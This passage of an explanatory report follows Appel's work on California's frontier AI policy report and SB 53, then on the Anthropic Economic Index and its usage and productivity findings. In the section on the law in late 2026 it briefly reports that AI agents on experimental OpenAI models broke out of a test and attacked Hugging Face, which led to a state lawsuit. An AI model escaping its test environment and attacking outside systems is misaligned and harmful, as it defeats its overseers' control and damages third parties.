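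Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a short, narrowly defined list of harms and expanding it later, because a broad definition could make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones. They also acknowledge that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as research on adverse vaccine reactions suggests. A reporting system works better when companies benefit from sharing information or get some protection for doing so.

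The last major question is which developers the rules should cover. Legislators usually answer it with a threshold, such as a requirement that applies only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computational operations. The report compares four kinds:

| What the threshold measures | Example | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Number of employees | Small companies can build powerful models |
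| The cost of the model | Computation used in training | Cost is a weak guide to risk |
| The model's abilities | Results on a test of hacking skills | Evaluators don't agree on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of business users | Nobody knows the number until after release |

Legislators favor training computation as a way to decide which models a rule covers because developers can estimate it before training begins. But it doesn't show how many people will use a model, and better algorithms let developers achieve the same abilities with less computation. The report concludes that computation might serve as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer attention, but that legislators shouldn't use it alone. Test results and actual impact are closer to what legislators care about, but they become available later. A rule about handling training data, for instance,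 is no use if a developer learns only after release that it applies.

The report therefore recommends that the state be able to change both what its thresholds measure and their values. This is sensible advice for a fast-moving technology, but it doesn't give legislators a threshold to put in a bill.

### What the public comments changed

CalMatters reported that the March draft was winning praise. The working group received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final report summarises them without naming who made which point, and says the group still disagreed with many of the criticisms.

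Some commenters thought the comparison with tobacco and oil companies was unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. The final report keeps the comparison but says it isn't meant to suggest that AI companies have the same motives. It also gives more attention to rewards for good behaviour, alongside penalties for bad. The difference the commenters identified is real, but outside checks are still needed because a company has a financial interest in what its own safety report says.

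Others complained that the draft didn't define an "adverse event" or explain the reporting process in detail. The working group responded by putting more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition and noting that people might tire of reporting to several systems. It still didn't write the definition, which left legislators the hardest part of designing the system.

Some commenters considered computation thresholds necessary, while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly. The group strengthened its case against using computation alone, but kept the idea of using it as a first filter.

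Commenters also raised AI's effects on workers and the future of work. The group considered these subjects outside the report's scope, based on its reading of Newsom's request. But the report calls for better data on how people use AI across the economy, and cites the Anthropic Economic Index, a project Appel later joined, as an example.

### What SB 53 took up and left out

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after announcing the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office described the law as responsive to the report's recommendations. The timing is consistent with this, since the California Legislature's analysis says the requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports came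 from Assembly amendments dated 5 September, less than three months after the final report. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were a little more reserved, saying the law "moves us towards" the principles they had set out.

| The report's advice | What SB 53 provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports | Companies write these documents themselves |
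| Whistleblower protection | Protection for people who disclose significant health and safety risks | Late amendments narrowed who is eligible |
| Third-party evaluation | No requirement for outside audits | A safe harbor for researchers |
| Adverse event reporting | Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can do so | A way to report less serious harms |
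| Thresholds that can change | The Department of Technology recommends updates every year | A threshold based on test results or impact |

SB 53 follows the report most closely on incident reporting, where it combines compulsory and voluntary reports and starts with a narrow set of events. It follows the report least on verification, because it mainly requires companies to describe their own practices, while the report treats transparency as insufficient unless someone checks it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) described how late amendments weakened the safeguards for employees.

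SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The report warned about both measures. An efficiently trained model could fall below the compute threshold, and a small company with a powerful model could fall below the revenue threshold. The revenue test does protect startups, which the report accepts as a reasonable aim.

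Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which likewise selects models by size, regardless of how people use them. The bills' different requirements probably mattered more. SB 53 requires developers to publish and report information, while SB 1047 would have required audits and a way to shut models down.

### The law in late 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with SB 53. Congress might still override these state laws. In June, two House members from opposite parties drafted a bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The California report had used tobacco to illustrate the danger of federal preemption, since weak federal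 rules on cigarettes had displaced stronger state efforts.

Moses describes two newer California laws on verification. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register from 2029. Neither law forces a developer to undergo an audit. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether independent verification should be mandatory. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also came out in September 2026. Singer and Cuéllar were among its thirteen authors, but Appel was not.

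By then the evidence for the risk of AI-enabled hacking had become clear. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the company now wanted the state to make the law tougher.

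California sued OpenAI in November. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that incident reporting depends on companies being equipped to notice incidents.

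## Economic research at Anthropic

At Anthropic, Appel mainly studied AI's effects on workers, which the California report had left out. She was a lead author of two editions of the Anthropic Economic Index and a co-author of a third. The Index is a series of reports and open datasets on how people use Claude across the economy.

### When Appel moved

It is unclear exactly when Appel moved from Stanford to Anthropic. Her fellowship at Stanford Impact Labs was for 2024–25, and her first known work for Anthropic, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), came out on 15 September 2025. The report analysed conversations from August, so she was probably working with the company by the end of that summer. However, her website still listed her Stanford post in December 2025. It may have been out of date, or the two positions may have overlapped.

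Neither Appel nor Anthropic appears to have published her job title, start date or current position. Her most recent confirmed credit is on the March 2026 Index report.

### How the Index works

Suppose someone in Brazil pastes a program into Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and asks Claude to fix an error. The conversation might end up in the Index's random sample of a million. No researcher reads it. A Claude model matches it to a task such as "modify existing software to correct errors" in O*NET, a US list of the tasks that make up each occupation. The person's IP address determines which country it counts toward. The researchers see only totals, and their system hides any country or task with too few conversations or accounts, to prevent anyone from identifying a user.

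Claude also classifies how the person worked with it. There are five patterns, in two groups:

- **Automation** covers directive use, where someone hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, where Claude does the task and the user reports back on the result.
- **Augmentation** covers learning about a topic, improving a piece of work together, and asking Claude to check work the user has already done.

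The conversation is directive if the person in Brazil takes the corrected program and leaves, but counts as learning if they ask why the error occurred.

These labels describe conversations rather than jobs. A teacher who has Claude format a worksheet has automated a task but is no closer to losing her job. Matching a conversation to an O*NET task also doesn't show that the user works in that occupation. A teenager fixing a computer game can count towards a programmer's task. When the team later measured why people were using Claude.ai, only 46% of conversations were for work.

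### Who uses Claude, and where

The September 2025 report, which Appel led with Peter McCrory and Alex Tamkin, was the first edition to compare countries. Total use says little by itself, because large countries tend to have more users. Appel and colleagues therefore introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index:

$$\text{usage index} = \frac{\text{country's share of Claude use}}{\text{country's share of working-age people}}$$

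A country that uses Claude in proportion to its population aged 15 to 64 scores 1. Singapore scored 4.6 because the sample contained about 5,400 conversations from there, when about 1,180 would be expected from its population. India had 7.2% of all conversations, the second-largest share after the United States, but it had about 27% of the working-age people in the countries counted, so it scored 0.27.

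Richer countries generally scored higher. A 1% increase in income per working-age person was associated with about 0.7% more use. Appel and colleagues warn that if AI makes its heaviest users more productive, it could widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

People in countries with low scores also delegated more, even after the team adjusted for the different tasks that people in each country brought to Claude. The researchers found this surprising and speculated that cultural and economic differences or the habits of early adopters might explain it.

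All the index's data come from one company, so someone in India who uses ChatGPT all day adds nothing to India's score. Claude is also especially popular with programmers, and computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of the Claude.ai conversations. The index therefore measures Claude's popularity as much as a country's demand for AI. The best way to address this is to use data from other companies, which have begun to appear. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which uses evidence from ChatGPT, cites both of the Index reports that Appel led.

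### Are people handing over more of their work?

Directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% of the Claude.ai sample in eight months, the September finding with the clearest implications for workers. For the first time, automation was more common than augmentation.

Appel and colleagues mainly suggest that Claude may have become able to do more tasks alone, or that users may have learned to delegate well. The first would put workers who do those tasks at greater risk of losing their jobs, while the second might raise wages for the users who adapted fastest. The mix of users might also have changed, and the data couldn't separate these possibilities.

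The team had also changed the model that classified conversations, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the previous edition to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. To check whether this affected the results, they reclassified the August conversations with the older model. It classed 45% as automation, compared with 49% for the newer one. Automation had been at 41% in January 2025, so the rise was about half as large when measured with the older model. Directive use had still risen significantly.

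Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in the January edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that directive use had fallen back to 32% by November 2025. Augmentation was again more common than automation, at 52% to 45%. They concluded that the long-term trend was still towards automation but that the August figures had made it look faster than it was. They thought new features, such as persistent memory, might have encouraged people to work with Claude rather than delegate to it.

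The September report also covered a million records from Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Businesses delegated much more than Claude.ai users did, with automation in 77% of the API records and about half of the Claude.ai conversations. Another 12% of the API records showed augmentation. This makes sense, because a program that sends Claude an invoice and files the answer does not need a back-and-forth conversation.

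But the 77% is probably too high, because each API record contains a single prompt and response, even if it comes from the middle of a longer exchange. A person who spent an hour improving a document with Claude through another company's app could look like someone who had delegated a series of small tasks. The sample also came from customers who accounted for only about half of Anthropic's direct API use.

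Appel and colleagues also looked at what might limit businesses' use of Claude. Price seemed to matter little, since among otherwise similar tasks, a 10% lower cost went with only about 3% more use. Access to information seemed to matter more, because customers who wanted long answers had to supply much longer inputs. A company can easily give Claude a program stored in one place, but a plan for keeping an important client may depend on what several salespeople remember. The researchers suggest that employees with this kind of knowledge could become more valuable as automation spreads.

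### Speed, success and productivity

Knowing that someone delegated a task doesn't show whether it was difficult or whether Claude did it well. The January 2026 report, which Appel led with Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory, added five "economic primitives", or simple measures of each conversation:

| Primitive | Example of what Claude estimates | Claude.ai average |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | How long a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours |
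| Human and AI skills | Years of education needed to understand the user's prompt | 12.2 years |
| Use case | Whether the conversation is for work, coursework or personal use | 46%, 19% and 35% |
| AI autonomy | How many decisions the user leaves to Claude, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 |
| Task success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% |

Autonomy is different from automation. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French delegates the whole task but leaves Claude few decisions to make.

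The team applied these measures to a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from 13 to 20 November 2025. They calculated each task's speedup by dividing the time a person would need alone by the time needed with Claude. On Claude.ai, the speedup was ninefold for tasks whose prompts required a high-school education and twelvefold for those requiring a college degree. Claude succeeded on 70% of tasks that needed less than a high-school education and 66% of college-level ones. People still gained more on complex tasks, because the drop in success was too small to offset the larger speedup.

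Claude's success rate was much lower on API tasks, at 49%. Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users do better because they can correct mistakes and try again. Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, so if they avoid those they expect Claude to fail, the success rate will be higher than it would be across all the tasks people do at work.

The more serious problem is that Claude rates its own work. The team compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai conversations whose users had sent feedback, which gave Anthropic permission to read them. For the API, they used internal and artificial examples. They kept only measures that were "directionally accurate", meaning that higher scores generally reflect more of what is being measured, and they warn against treating any as exact.

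That is reasonable for comparing tasks, but less reassuring for a figure like 67%, where the exact level matters. The outside checks don't help much either. They show that Claude's time estimates correlate with how long software tasks actually take, and its education estimates with the education of workers in each occupation. Neither check tests whether Claude can recognise its own failures, such as a program that looks finished when the conversation ends but crashes later.

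The success rates have a large effect on the report's economic forecast. Anthropic had previously estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade. That estimate assumed that Claude's help always worked. Appel and colleagues corrected it by multiplying the time saved on each task by its success rate. Leaving out the later step that spreads the gain over ten years, the calculation is

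$$G = \sum_i w_i \, s_i \, \ln\left(\frac{h_i}{a_i}\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the task's share of wages, $s_i$ is its success rate, and $h_i$ and $a_i$ are the times needed without and with Claude.

The correction reduced the estimate to 1.2 points a year using the Claude.ai data and 1.0 using the API data. Multiplying the original estimate by the average success rates gives roughly the same results, since 67% of 1.8 is 1.2. If Claude overestimates its own success, the new estimates are too high. The formula also treats a failed attempt as saving no time, when it may waste some.

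Slow tasks can also limit the gains from speeding up other parts of a job. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still has to spend the same time in the classroom. When the team assumed that workers couldn't easily replace slow tasks with fast ones, and also allowed for failures, the estimates fell to 0.8 points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API.

The original estimate of 1.8 points is also less reliable than it appears. The January report reproduced it by counting only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the sample, a cut-off the team chose because it matched the earlier result. Including every task would have given about 5 points. Correcting for failures improves the forecast, but the result depends so heavily on such choices that it is better evidence of which factors matter than of how fast the economy will grow.

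The success rates are more useful for comparing occupations. Earlier editions counted how many of a job's tasks appeared in the Claude data, and by January 49% of jobs had at least a quarter of their tasks represented. The new measure estimates how much of the working day Claude could handle successfully. Data entry workers scored high even though only two of their nine listed tasks appeared in the data, because one of those two takes up most of their time. Microbiologists scored lower than their task count would suggest because Claude can't do their laboratory work.

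If Claude took over every task it was already doing, travel agents would lose trip planning and keep ticketing, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiation. Overall, the work left to people would require less skill, although the researchers acknowledge that Claude performs worst on complex tasks and may need skilled people to check its work.

### Experience with Claude

Massenkoff, Eva Lyubich and McCrory led the March 2026 report, and Appel was a co-author. The team compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, and found that the experienced users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. Part of the difference came from the tasks they chose. It shrank to about three points among people doing the same kind of task, and was about four after the team also accounted for the model, purpose and country. People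 may get better at using Claude with practice, but those who found it useless had probably left before the team took its sample, and the data can't fully separate these explanations. Experienced users also delegated less than new ones, contrary to the team's suggestion a year earlier that sophisticated users might automate more.

### Who can check the results

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see Claude's effects on work, but its researchers do not simply repeat the views of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) contrasted the January report with Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. This contrast is only weak evidence of independence, because a calmer message might also help sell Claude. The team gave better evidence when it published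 a correction that cut its own productivity estimate by a third or more.

The main safeguard is that Anthropic publishes the underlying data under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. *aieconindex*, a package for the statistical language R, makes them easier to analyse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have used the distinction between automation and augmentation to study changes in the labour market.

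The published data are totals from conversations that Claude has already classified. Outsiders can test the conclusions that Appel and her co-authors drew from those totals, but they can't read the conversations to check whether Claude classified them correctly. They depend on Anthropic for that, just as they depend on Meta for the records behind Appel's study of fake accounts. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave outsiders slightly more access by letting three research groups design their own studies and run them through its privacy-preserving system.

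### Where the figures stand now

The June 2026 report, on which Appel has no confirmed credit, was still the latest edition in mid-November, according to Anthropic's dashboard. It helps explain why the share of automation on Claude.ai hasn't kept rising. By then many people were using Claude Code, a tool that can work on a task for hours. Anthropic found that the typical chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that did so took a single human prompt. Some delegation has therefore moved off Claude.ai, so the Claude.ai figures alone now understate it.

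The June report also added a survey linked to the usage records of about 9,700 respondents. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their job. People who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right, but they may also delegate more because they already like AI. The respondents aren't representative of workers in general, since about 30% had computer or mathematical jobs and only 12% were women.

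The economics team has started to study what employers are doing more directly than usage records and expectations allow, in two papers that don't list Appel as an author. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but the interviews for its *Working with AI* (2026) suggest a similar trend. People at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.
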